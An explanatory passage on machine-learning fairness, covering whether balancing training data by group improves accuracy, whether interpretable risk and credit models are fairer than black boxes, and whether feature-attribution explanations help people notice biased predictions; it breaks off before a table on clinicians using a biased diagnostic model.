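Alloula and colleagues looked for a way to predict when a group's share of the data matters. They took models already trained on a random sample of a data set and trained them further, a step called *fine-tuning*. For each pair of groups, they prepared 11 fine-tuning sets of equal size, in which one group supplied from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%. They fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy across these sets.

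The slopes for individual groups ranged from zero to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 would mean that accuracy rose by 14 percentage points as the group's share went from 0% to 100%. The table gives some of the slopes in percentage points, averaged over the two groups in each pair. The models were trained to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays, cancer in skin images and abuse in online comments.

| Pair of groups | Whole model fine-tuned | Only the last step fine-tuned |
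|---|---|---|
| Skin images, by source of the image | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin images, by sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Skin images, by age | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Skin images, split at random | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Comments that do or don't mention sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| X-rays, front or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| X-rays, by sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X-rays, white or non-white patients | −0.3 | −0.2 |

A random split of the skin images produced a slope of −1.0, so slopes of about that size in that data may be due to chance. Sex made a clear difference for skin images but hardly any for X-rays, which suggests that a developer can't assume balancing by sex will always help or never help.

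No obvious explanation predicted which groups would benefit in all three data sets. A group's share of the earlier training data was not significantly related to the benefit in any of them. Groups for which the model initially performed badly gained more in the X-rays and the comments, but not in the skin images. Differences in the outcome's frequency mattered only in the comments.

The remaining hypothesis, from Alloula and colleagues, is that a group's share of the training data matters when the model represents that group differently from others. An image model first converts an image into a list of numbers, called a *representation*. Its last step draws a boundary between the lists that mean "ill" and those that mean "healthy". If images of ill men and ill women produce similar lists, and images of healthy men and healthy women do too, a boundary learned from men will also work for women.

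One experiment used a model that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The digits were red or green, and the model represented both colors in much the same way. After fine-tuning on one color, it still worked on the other. But the model represented digits below 5 differently from higher ones, and fine-tuning on only one of these groups sharply reduced its accuracy on the other.

### What the theorem proves

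The researchers also proved a limit on how much a group's share of the data can matter. They measured the difference between two groups' representations by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability that a representation falls within any region. It is 0 if the groups' representations are distributed identically and 1 if they don't overlap. They calculated it separately for people with and without the outcome, so a difference in disease rates alone does not increase the distance.

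If the distance is at most ε in both cases, then for two models that differ only in the last step:

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

For example, if the distance is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 1 point, changing the mix of groups could alter either group's accuracy by at most 5 points.

The bound is guaranteed only if accuracy gives equal total weight to people with the outcome and people without it, as it does in the researchers' experiments. It can fail with ordinary accuracy. Suppose a population has equal numbers of men and women, and 90% of the women and 10% of the men are ill. If a model that classifies everyone as healthy replaces one that classifies everyone as ill, overall accuracy stays at 50%, but accuracy for women drops from 90% to 10%, even if the two sexes have identical representations.

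The theorem shows that balance can't matter much when the representations are similar, but it doesn't show that balance must matter when they differ. It also applies only if the representations stay fixed while the last step changes, so it doesn't cover the largest effects in the table, which came from fine-tuning the whole model.

In experiments where Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch, groups with more distinct representations still tended to be more sensitive to their share of the data, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.93. They also trained a model to represent groups more similarly, which reduced the distance between the groups' representations by about 13% and the accuracy slope from 0.01 to zero. This fits the hypothesis, but the slope was already tiny.

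### Checking before collecting more data

A developer with a trained model can measure these distances before paying for new data. This requires a modest sample with labels and group membership. The developer runs the sample through the model, extracts the representations just before the last step, and measures the distance between groups separately for people with and without the outcome. Small samples make groups look more different than they are, so the developer should also split the sample at random and use the distance between the parts as a baseline.

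Alloula and colleagues tried this on two general-purpose X-ray models, each trained on over a million images. The models' representations differed most by imaging features such as view and scanner type, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. As predicted, balancing the fine-tuning data by view or scanning procedure improved average accuracy across the groups by 2 or 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or race did little. A hospital with a limited budget might therefore do better to collect more images from the missing views.

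The method can't assess a group that is missing from the sample, and it may be unreliable for small groups, such as one in the skin data with only 60 images. Alloula and colleagues tested reallocating a fixed number of examples, not adding more. They also divided people into broad pairs such as white and non-white, so a null result for that pair could hide a benefit for one ethnic group.

### When more images of women did not help women

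Some performance gaps persist even when a model is trained only on the group it performs worse on. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays, using training sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% female. In the NIH data, the models detected a collapsed lung better in men than in women, even when trained only on women. In the CheXpert data, they did better on women whatever the mix.

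Weng and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because breast tissue obscures the lungs. They cropped out the bottom two-fifths of every image, and the gap remained. They also trained models on each data set and tested them on both. Large gaps for this disease appeared only in tests on the NIH images, regardless of which data set the model was trained on. This suggests the gap comes from something about those images or their labels, which more training images of women would not correct.

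Treatment visible in the image could be part of the cause. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models were more likely to miss the condition in patients without a drain. If more of the men in a data set already had drains when they were X-rayed, a model would appear to work better on men because it was partly detecting the drains. But Weng and colleagues found that changing the proportion of women in the training data affected accuracy for some diseases, so their results don't show that balance is pointless.

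A model can sometimes work better for one group when it is trained on data from another. In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) trained models to outline organs in CT scans. In one data set, a model trained only on men outlined women's left kidneys slightly better than a model trained on the same number of women. But in another data set, models outlined men's kidneys about 6% less accurately when the training data contained no men.

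Čevora and colleagues suggest that the men's scans were more useful because their kidneys varied more in size. If so, a developer might need a wider range of kidneys, whatever the patients' sex. This explanation is tentative because the researchers made 64 comparisons by age and sex, and about three would appear significant by chance if neither mattered.

Balanced data does help in other tasks. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) trained fake-video detectors on balanced and unbalanced datasets of the same size. The detectors trained on balanced data were more accurate and had smaller gaps between groups.

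### Merging data from different hospitals

A developer who needs data on more patients from a small group often has to get it from another hospital. The model can then learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on chest X-rays from one of four sources, then added X-rays from a second source. They tested both versions on four groups, the ill and healthy patients from each of the two sources, and recorded the accuracy for the group where it was lowest. Adding the second source lowered that accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though the test included patients from that source.

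The likely reason is that disease rates differ between hospitals. About 6.8% of the X-rays from Boston had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.3% of those from the NIH. A model trained on both can reduce its average error by giving higher scores to any X-ray that looks like it came from Boston. It then becomes more likely to miss pneumonia in NIH patients and to raise false alarms in Boston. If a developer added the second hospital because it treated more Black patients, the new data could make the model miss more illness in the group it was meant to help.

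Rafferty and Rajan's tests showed that a model can easily tell these four sources apart. One of Compton and colleagues' models identified the source of an X-ray correctly 73% of the time from only the 8 × 8 pixels at its center. In 37 of the 47 cases where the extra data did harm, accuracy changed as expected if the models used this shortcut, rising for patients who fitted their hospital's usual pattern and falling for the others.

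Compton and colleagues then discarded healthy patients from the source with the lower disease rate until the rates matched. This improved the result in 45 of the 47 cases, but the combined data beat a single hospital's data in only 33 of them. In 26 of the 61 cases where the second source had originally helped, discarding patients made the model worse, probably because it had less data.

The models in this study were often poor at finding disease. For pneumonia, the median accuracy in the worst group was 16%. A developer would probably choose a different threshold before using such a model, which might change how often extra data did harm.

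Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, found similarly mixed results with intensive-care records. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. On average, the best choice of second hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Neither the group's share of the added records nor the number of its members reliably predicted the effect.

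The group's accuracy tended to improve when the new data brought the share of its members whom the model flagged closer to the share who had the outcome. Some relationship is inevitable, because a model that flags far too many or too few people can't be very accurate, so this pattern is a less useful guide than it seems. Chance also affected the results, because Tan and colleagues tested each model on only 400 patients. In a hospital where 7% of patients were Black, that would include about 28 Black patients, and one extra error among them would change the group's accuracy by 3.6 points.

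### Groups that are too small or varied to sample well

Some groups are so small that even several hospitals can't supply enough cases. Each of the 12 hospitals in Tan and colleagues' main data set had records of more than 2,000 intensive-care stays, but only 3 to 61 were for Asian patients, for a total of 306. Combining the hospitals' records would still leave few cases of most illnesses, and would risk teaching the model to recognize the hospitals.

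People with disabilities differ so much from one another that adding more people with one condition to the data may do nothing for those with another. Suppose an employer trains a model on 100,000 recorded job interviews, and 1,000 of the applicants have a condition that affects their speech, which matches their 1% share of all applicants. If they are spread evenly across 20 conditions, the model has only 50 examples of each. If the employer hired 10% of them, the model has only 5 successful applicants per condition to learn from.

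The disability-rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening argues in *The Limits of Representation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that representative data may be impossible to obtain for some disabled people. Under human rights law, disability arises from the interaction between an impairment and barriers in a person's surroundings. Medical records can help identify an impairment, but they may not show whether a building has a ramp or an employer allows extra time. Duell-Piening also cites a 2019 warning by Guo and colleagues that AI methods may treat disabled people as outliers even when the training data includes them.

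Collecting more detail can also put people at risk. A record with no name may still identify someone if it combines, for example, a rare disability with their migration background and sexual orientation. People may have good reasons not to disclose a disability, and Duell-Piening argues that they should remain free to decline. But if those who decline differ from those who agree, the data will remain unrepresentative however many people the developer asks.

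Duell-Piening cites Wald's proposal to adapt systems to individuals instead of sorting people into classes. In the interview example, an applicant might choose to answer in writing, so the employer would not need to collect hundreds of recordings from people with the same condition.

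## Are interpretable models fairer than black-box models?

Besides changing the data, developers can try to reduce bias by using an interpretable model instead of a *black box*, a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or kept secret by its owner. People may then spot a flaw, but they still have to fix it, and even a model that fits on an index card can treat groups unequally.

### Scoring one person by hand

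*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2022) fits this points table to records from Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica obtained its COMPAS data. The table predicts whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years.

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or younger | 1 |
| Four or more earlier misdemeanor charges | 1 |
| Any charge in the last three years | 1 |

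The estimated risk is 1/(1 + e^(2 − points)), which is 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three.

A 28-year-old with two earlier misdemeanor charges, the latest 18 months ago, gets one point for age, none for the number of charges and one for the recent charge, so the estimate is 50%. If a clerk had recorded four charges by mistake, the estimate would be 73%, and the defendant could find the error and dispute it.

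The table's weaknesses are also easy to find. It counts charges that never led to a conviction, so people in heavily policed areas may get points more easily. It omits the seriousness of the current offense, so a judge who reads it knows to consider that separately.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such advantages should rule out black boxes in most high-stakes decisions. COMPAS doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime either, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also requires more than 130 entries, so if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Each error matters more on the short form, though, because a single point can raise the estimate from 27% to 50%.

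Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matches a black box for 90% of people is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell which group they are in. Even an explanation that reproduces the predictions can give the wrong reasons. For example, if a black box uses age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race, an explanation could attribute a high score to race even though the model never used it.

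Rudin says ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a formula that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The objection doesn't affect ProPublica's false positive rates, which it calculated by counting outcomes.

On fairness itself, Rudin makes a more modest claim, which is that people can detect and debate bias more easily in an interpretable model.

### Do short models predict as well as complex ones?

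Rudin argues that a model doesn't have to be complex to be accurate, though many researchers assume it does, at least for data with a modest number of meaningful inputs, such as age and number of arrests. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

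Rudin reports that a list of three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. In a 2018 study, Angelino and others likewise found that COMPAS was no more accurate than very simple models based on age and criminal history.

Wang and colleagues made a broader comparison, using data on 1,954 people in Florida and about 250,000 in Kentucky. The table gives AUCs for predicting any new offense within two years. A new charge counted as an offense in Florida, but in Kentucky it counted only if it led to a conviction.

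| | Florida | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Three-line points table | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| XGBoost, a black box | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | not tested |
| Public Safety Assessment (PSA) | 0.605 | 0.711 |

The Florida points table did about as well as COMPAS, since the difference of 0.007 is well within the variation between test samples. But matching COMPAS is a weak test, because an AUC of 0.631 is poor and COMPAS's developers seem to have designed the score for people on parole, not for defendants awaiting trial.

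Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretable models involve no practical loss of accuracy. That is true of the *explainable boosting machine*, which fits a curve for each input and adds up the values, along with terms for some pairs of inputs. A reader can inspect each curve, but the Kentucky data had about 40 inputs, and nobody could work out a score from that many charts in a bail hearing. The three-line table, which anyone can use, had an AUC 0.05 below XGBoost's in Kentucky. A table with 28 lines and decimal weights reached 0.748, so most of the loss came from limiting the table to three lines.

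Rudin co-wrote both the Angelino study and the comparison by Wang and colleagues, so results from other researchers are useful. In *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris tested eight models on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the best model they considered interpretable and 0.74 for a decision tree. XGBoost's predictions were correct for 74% of people and the best interpretable model's for 71%, a difference of roughly 230 people in a test group of 7,807.

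The size of the gap also depends on which models count as interpretable. The best interpretable model in Georgia was a form of logistic regression that could use 62 inputs. Wang and colleagues classify the same type of model as a black box because it can include too many terms to follow.

### Are the accurate short models also fair?

Wang and colleagues checked fairness only in Kentucky, because the Florida groups were too small. They assessed calibration and whether a model's AUC was similar across groups.

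| AUC in Kentucky | Black | White | Other | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-line points table | 0.705 | 0.708 | 0.620 | 0.699 | 0.712 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| PSA | 0.692 | 0.713 | 0.653 | 0.714 | 0.709 |

The AUCs for Black and white defendants were close, as were those for men and women. The points table and the boosting machine were also well calibrated for these groups, but the PSA's raw score was poorly calibrated at its highest values, which few people received.

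All three models performed worse for the "other" group, which combined Asian, Indian and other defendants and made up 2.5% of the data. People in this group reoffended less often than Black and white defendants with the same scores. Replacing the boosting machine with the simpler points table also lowered the AUC most for this group, by 0.076, compared with about 0.04 for Black and white defendants. The pattern was similar for violent offenses.

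These results don't show that interpretable models are fairer than black boxes, because all three models in the fairness test were interpretable. The test also left out false positive rates, the measure at the center of the COMPAS dispute, because Wang and colleagues wanted to assess scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. Simplicity alone doesn't equalize those rates. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which a model as simple as one that used only age had disparities in false positives and false negatives similar to those of COMPAS.

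Interpretability was a poor guide to fairness when Ingram and colleagues compared interpretable and black-box models on six measures of disparity. The decision tree had the smallest average disparity between men and women, but four of its six measures still fell outside the range that auditors usually accept. The interpretable logistic regression had the same average disparity between the sexes as XGBoost, a black-box model. For race, that logistic regression and two black-box models tied for the smallest average disparity.

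### Moving a model to another state

Courts often use risk tools built on data from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tested this practice by training models on data from one of two states and applying them in the other, using only the inputs that both data sets contained.

| AUC | Florida model in Florida | Kentucky model in Florida | Kentucky model in Kentucky | Florida model in Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
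| Points table | 0.622 | 0.568 | 0.704 | 0.649 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.663 | 0.612 | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| XGBoost | 0.659 | 0.617 | 0.757 | 0.689 |

Every model, interpretable or not, became less accurate when it was moved from one state to the other. Part of the drop may be because the two states define an offense differently.

With the points tables, though, a reader can see what changed. Kentucky's table ignores age and gives one point each for having at least two, three and five earlier arrests that led to convictions. If the 28-year-old's two charges came from separate arrests and both led to convictions, the Kentucky table would give one point and a risk of 27%, compared with 50% in Florida. A Kentucky court that adopted the Florida table would probably overestimate risk, because 20% of people in the Kentucky data reoffended by that state's definition, compared with 46% in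 Florida.

### How a simple rule can create inequality

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simplicity itself reduces fairness. In their model, an organization chooses among applicants from an advantaged group, A, and a disadvantaged group, D. An applicant's true value depends on their characteristics, not their group, but fewer people in D have the characteristics that predict success. A simple rule ignores some characteristics and scores all applicants who match on the rest at their average value.

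Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading application essays. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and D, have identical grades and compete for 30 places. Applicants with strong essays have a 90% chance of graduating, and the others have a 60% chance. Group A has 40 applicants with strong essays, and group D has 20.

| How the college fills 30 places | From A | From D | Expected graduates |
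|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays and draws lots | 15 | 15 | 20.7 |
| Ignores essays but uses group | 30 | 0 | 21.6 |
| Draws lots among strong essays | 20 | 10 | 27 |
| Takes strong essays, group D first | 10 | 20 | 27 |

If the college reads the essays, an applicant's group gives it no further information. If it doesn't, a college that wants more graduates has a reason to prefer group A, where the average chance of graduating is 72%, compared with 66% in D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that any simple rule of this kind that ignores group creates such an incentive. Adding group membership makes the rule more accurate and reduces D's share of the places.

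Something similar may have happened when some US governments barred employers from asking about criminal records. A large field experiment by Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks then increased. Employers who could no longer see applicants' records may have relied more on race.

The other theorem is about accuracy and equity, where equity means D's share of the places. For any simple rule, some more complex rule does at least as well on both for every number of places, and better on both for at least one number. In the table, the last row is better than the first on both.

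A more complex rule isn't automatically fairer. When the college starts reading essays and changes nothing else, D's places fall from 15 to 10. In the last row, D gets more places only because the college favors D among applicants with equally strong essays. The proof similarly separates strong applicants in D, or weak applicants in A, from others with the same score. The better rule may therefore have to treat people differently by group, which US colleges can no longer do with race.

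The theorems also assume that the organization knows each applicant's true value. If its labels understate the success of people in D, a more detailed rule could reproduce that error more precisely. Their definition of a simple rule covers short rule lists and small decision trees but fits points tables only loosely, because a points table calculates scores from a formula instead of averaging the outcomes of similar people. Many black boxes also group applicants who differ, since developers limit a model's detail to stop it fitting chance patterns. So the theorems are an argument against discarding useful information, whether or not the resulting model is readable.

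### Choosing among equally accurate models

Developers can often reduce a disparity without making a model more complex, because many models may be about equally accurate. Suppose a lender tests two models on 500 people from each of two groups, all of whom would repay. The first model wrongly refuses 30 people in group A and 70 in group B. The second wrongly refuses 50 in each. If both make the same number of errors on people who would default, they are equally accurate, but the gap between the groups' wrongful refusal rates is 8 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second. The second model closes the gap partly by wrongly refusing 20 more people in group A.

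Researchers call the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one the *Rashomon set*. A model belongs to the set if

its error ≤ (1 + ε) × the lowest error

where ε is the extra error that the developer will tolerate. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and ε is 1%, the set contains every model with an error of up to 30.3%.

Interpretable models have an advantage here. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithms can list every model in the set for some simple types, such as rule lists and decision trees, although this becomes slow as the number of possible rules grows. For complex models, developers usually retrain on resampled data and find only part of the set, so a fairer model may exist even if the search doesn't find one.

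A search can also find a model that only looks fairer. Suppose the lender's test data include 200 people from each group who would repay, and a model approves about 70% of them. Chance could shift the measured gap between the groups' approval rates by about 9 points in either direction. If the lender tests hundreds of models and picks the one with the smallest gap, that gap will probably be small partly by chance, so the lender should test the model again on new people.

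If the labels are biased, the model with the smallest measured gap may not have the smallest true gap. US lenders also have one fewer legal reason to search for a less discriminatory model now that Regulation B no longer includes an effects test.

### Models that only some people can read

Some developers try to avoid the choice between a readable model and an accurate one by combining the two. A *hybrid* model applies readable rules to some people and sends everyone else to a black box. Jabbar Zare and colleagues give an example trained on the COMPAS data:

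- If the person has no earlier crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
- If the person has more than five earlier crimes and is aged 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
- If the person has one to three earlier crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
- Otherwise, use a random forest.

A 40-year-old with two earlier crimes gets a prediction that anyone can check, while a 28-year-old with the same record gets one from a random forest, which is hard to interpret. If a larger share of one racial group's defendants are young, its members will get interpretable predictions less often.

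Hybrid models decide some cases with readable rules and the rest with a black box. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured the gap between groups in the share of people who got readable rules, using thousands of hybrid models trained with four methods on three data sets. In some cases the gap approached 100 percentage points, so nearly everyone in one group got readable rules and nearly everyone in another got the black box. On the COMPAS data, one method generally gave Black defendants readable decisions less often than other groups. The gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three-quarters of people.

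The researchers then made two of the methods reject any set of rules whose coverage differed by more than 5 points between groups in the training data. This also greatly reduced the coverage gap among people outside the training data, with little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. It often reduced disparities in the predictions. Among the COMPAS models that applied readable rules to the most people, tightening the limit from 25 points to 5 cut one method's average equal-opportunity gap between men and women from about 25 points to 18, with reoffending as the positive outcome. But the limit didn't make the assignment less arbitrary for individuals, because two equally accurate hybrids could still send the same person to different parts of the model.

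### Credit scores with a readable part

Another design gives everyone a partly readable score. *FINDR* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook, 2026) adds the output of a logistic regression, whose weights a lender can read, to that of a neural network. It removes from the network anything the regression could express, so the regression's weights capture those effects. The table shows results for four of the paper's eight public credit data sets. The last column gives the regression's share of the variation in scores.

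| | Logistic regression AUC | Neural network AUC | Combined model AUC | Readable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.774 | 53% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.669 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 40% |
| South German | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.823 | 96% |
| UK Credit | 0.712 | 0.729 | 0.722 | 75% |

The combined model was nearly as accurate as the neural network, but it was least readable where the network helped most. In the Taiwan data, using the readable part alone would have changed the decision for 8% of borrowers. For the input where the two most often moved in opposite directions, a change that raised risk according to the readable part lowered the full model's estimate in 47% of cases. A lender that used the readable part to explain refusals could therefore mislead applicants.

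The readable part and the full model never disagreed about a decision in the UK data, but the test counted a disagreement only if their estimates of default risk fell on opposite sides of 50%. Only 4% of those borrowers defaulted, so few estimates would have come near 50%. A lender with a 10% risk limit might find many more disagreements.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues also trained the models with a penalty for scoring borrowers aged 25 or under differently from older borrowers with the same outcome. In the Taiwan and Give Me Some Credit data, the neural network and the combined model generally predicted better than logistic regression at the same level of disparity. In most of the other data sets the three models performed similarly, and in the South German data logistic regression reached a small disparity more directly. In a set of vehicle loans, a strong penalty cut the combined model's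 AUC from 0.641 to 0.513, barely better than guessing.

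## Do explanations help people notice and correct a biased prediction?

An organization that keeps using a black-box model can attach a post-hoc explanation to each prediction and rely on a person to catch the biased ones. For this to work, the explanation must reflect what the model did, and the reader must recognize the bias in it and make a better decision. Suppose a biased model wrongly refuses loans to 100 women. If the explanation reveals the cause in 90 cases, and a loan officer recognizes the bias in 30 of those and overturns 20, 80 women still don't get a loan. The officer may also overturn some refusals that were correct.

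### How an explanation divides up a prediction

Most of the explanations that researchers have tested use *feature attribution*, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. Suppose a woman applies for a loan from a bank whose model uses only the size of the loan and the applicant's college. The bank approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying on time is at least 50%.

| What the model has to go on | Estimated chance of repaying on time |
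|---|---|
| Nothing (the average for all applicants) | 60% |
| Her loan size only | 54% |
| Her college only | 50% |
| Both | 40% |

A popular method called SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the effect of each. Loan size lowers the estimate by 6 points if it comes first (from 60% to 54%) and by 10 if it comes after college (from 50% to 40%), so its share is 8 points. College lowers the estimate by 10 or 14 points, depending on the order, so its share is 12. Together they account for the whole drop from 60% to 40%.

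LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a short weighted sum to the results. The sum approximates how the model treats similar applicants.

The loan officer sees a chart with two bars, −8 for loan size and −12 for college. But suppose the applicant went to a women's college, and the model learned the college penalty from records biased against women. If the model had used sex directly, the longer bar would be labeled "sex", and the officer would probably object. Because the bar is labeled "college", the officer could mistake it for a judgment about the applicant's education. The bias would be even easier to miss if the model had spread the 12 points evenly over college, occupation and part-time work.

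### What explanations are supposed to do for fairness

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims into seven types. The table pairs each type with an objection from the survey.

| What explanations are supposed to do | Objection |
|---|---|
| Make decisions fair in some general sense | People can understand a model fully and still consider it unfair |
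| Let people measure unfairness | A small weight on race doesn't mean that groups get equal outcomes |
| Reveal where unfairness comes from | The answer depends on an often unstated definition of fairness |
| Help people reduce unfairness | Removing differences between groups can favor patterns that suit the majority |
| Help people judge whether a model is fair | An explanation can make an unfair model look fair |
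| Make people feel that a model is fair | People may trust a model less once they understand its bias |
| Let decision-makers apply their own idea of fairness | Misled readers may accept wrong predictions or overturn right ones |

Deck and colleagues found that many of the articles didn't specify clearly which kind of fairness was meant or who would benefit. They also found that some researchers had treated a small weight on a protected attribute as a guarantee of equal selection rates, when it is neither necessary nor sufficient for them. The bank that knew only its borrowers' areas gave group no weight but still refused far more of group B. LIME and SHAP don't account for such correlations between inputs. A large weight can also be desirable if the other inputs predict outcomes differently in each group.

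### Are explanations equally accurate for every group?

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how often an explanation's simple formula gave the same yes-or-no prediction as the model it was meant to explain. They trained neural networks on four data sets and explained the predictions with LIME.

In census income data, the rate of agreement differed by 21 percentage points between men and women. In data on law students, it was 21 points below average for one racial group. But the gap was only 2.4 points between two racial groups in data on reoffending, and 1.4 points between the sexes in data on deaths in intensive care. Under-representation doesn't fully explain these gaps, because the census figures imply that explanations were less accurate for men, who make up two-thirds of the data.

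An explanation that is more accurate for one group than another can distort a reader's view of the whole model. Suppose a model approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and a formula that imitates it approves 48% and 40%. Anyone who relied on the formula would see a gap of 8 points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the difference between these two gaps always equals the difference between the formula's average errors in the two groups. Here the formula is 2 points too low for A and 10 points too high for B, a difference of 12 points.

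SHAP had no such gaps when it used every input, because the shares it assigns to the inputs add up exactly to the model's prediction. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs, which people often do to make an explanation readable. For small decision trees, another kind of explanation, balancing the groups in the data used to fit them mostly didn't help. Giving LIME's formula extra training on the cases it got wrong narrowed the gaps in three of the four data sets.

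Explanations of language models have similar problems. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six attribution methods on five language models, partly with pairs of sentences that were identical except for words such as "he" and "she". Explanations for the male and female versions differed in how accurately they reflected the model, how complex they were and how much they changed after small edits to the text. The differences remained when the researchers trained the models only on unbiased data, so the explanation methods were probably the main cause.

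Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that equal accuracy would not be enough either, because some groups may be less able to understand an explanation or act on it.

### Do people recognize bias that works through a proxy?

The women's college in the loan example comes from an experiment in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023). Goyal, Baumler and colleagues took real applications from the lending website Prosper and added invented details about each applicant's sex or college. They trained models that were biased against women, either directly by sex or indirectly through attendance at a women's college. Then 350 people in the US each judged ten applications with a model's help. The model predicted that three of the five men would repay on time, but only two of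 the five women. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction.

People were more likely to notice that the model was unfair when the chart included sex, but the chart made no significant difference when it included college instead. One participant accepted the penalty for a women's college, commenting, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

In both cases, people who saw the charts approved fewer women than people who saw only the predictions. The charts may have given even those who noticed the bias reasons to agree with the model. The charts raised measured accuracy, but the researchers had built women's disadvantage into the repayment records, so agreeing with a biased prediction was more likely to count as correct.

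The researchers then told participants that the model approved women at about two-thirds of the rate for men. They also told some participants in the college version which colleges were mostly female. After this, people in the college version who saw charts approved more women. But their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had received neither charts nor warnings, so the warnings seem mainly to have undone the harm from the charts.

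The form of the explanation may matter too. An earlier study of more than 160 online workers, *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019), found that some styles of explanation were better at exposing unfairness across a whole model, and others at exposing unfair treatment of a particular case.

### Do people overturn the right predictions?

Someone who suspects bias still has to work out which predictions are wrong. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, 8 of which were right. The other six followed gender stereotypes, labeling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

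One group saw no explanation. For a second group, LIME highlighted words related to the job, such as "research". For a third, it highlighted words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband". These highlights came from two real models that used different words but made the same 14 recommendations.

Neither kind of highlighting improved accuracy. People were right 59% of the time with no explanation, 57% with job-related words highlighted and 58% with gendered words highlighted, and the differences were not significant. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people who saw gendered words highlighted were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overturn a recommendation than those who saw job-related words, but they overturned both correct and wrong recommendations.

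Even so, highlighting gendered words reduced one disparity. Without explanations, people wrongly classified 41% of the female professors as teachers, compared with 22% of the male professors. This 19-point difference is the equal-opportunity gap when "professor" is the positive outcome. Highlighting gendered words reduced the gap to 10 points, because people made fewer of these errors about women and more about men. Highlighting job-related words widened it. As with the college that balanced its training data, the improvement came from moving errors between groups. An employer might still prefer that result, but it doesn't show that people could tell which recommendations were wrong.

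Participants also gave the model that used job-related words a higher fairness rating, 3.5 out of 5 compared with 2.5, although both models made the same mistakes. Those who gave the lowest ratings overturned 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. An explanation that looks reasonable can therefore discourage people from checking a model that is just as biased.

### What happened when clinicians used a biased model?

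Online workers have little experience of hiring or lending, so professionals might do better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

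Each clinician assessed two cases unaided and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had most affected the prediction. The table gives the change from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%.

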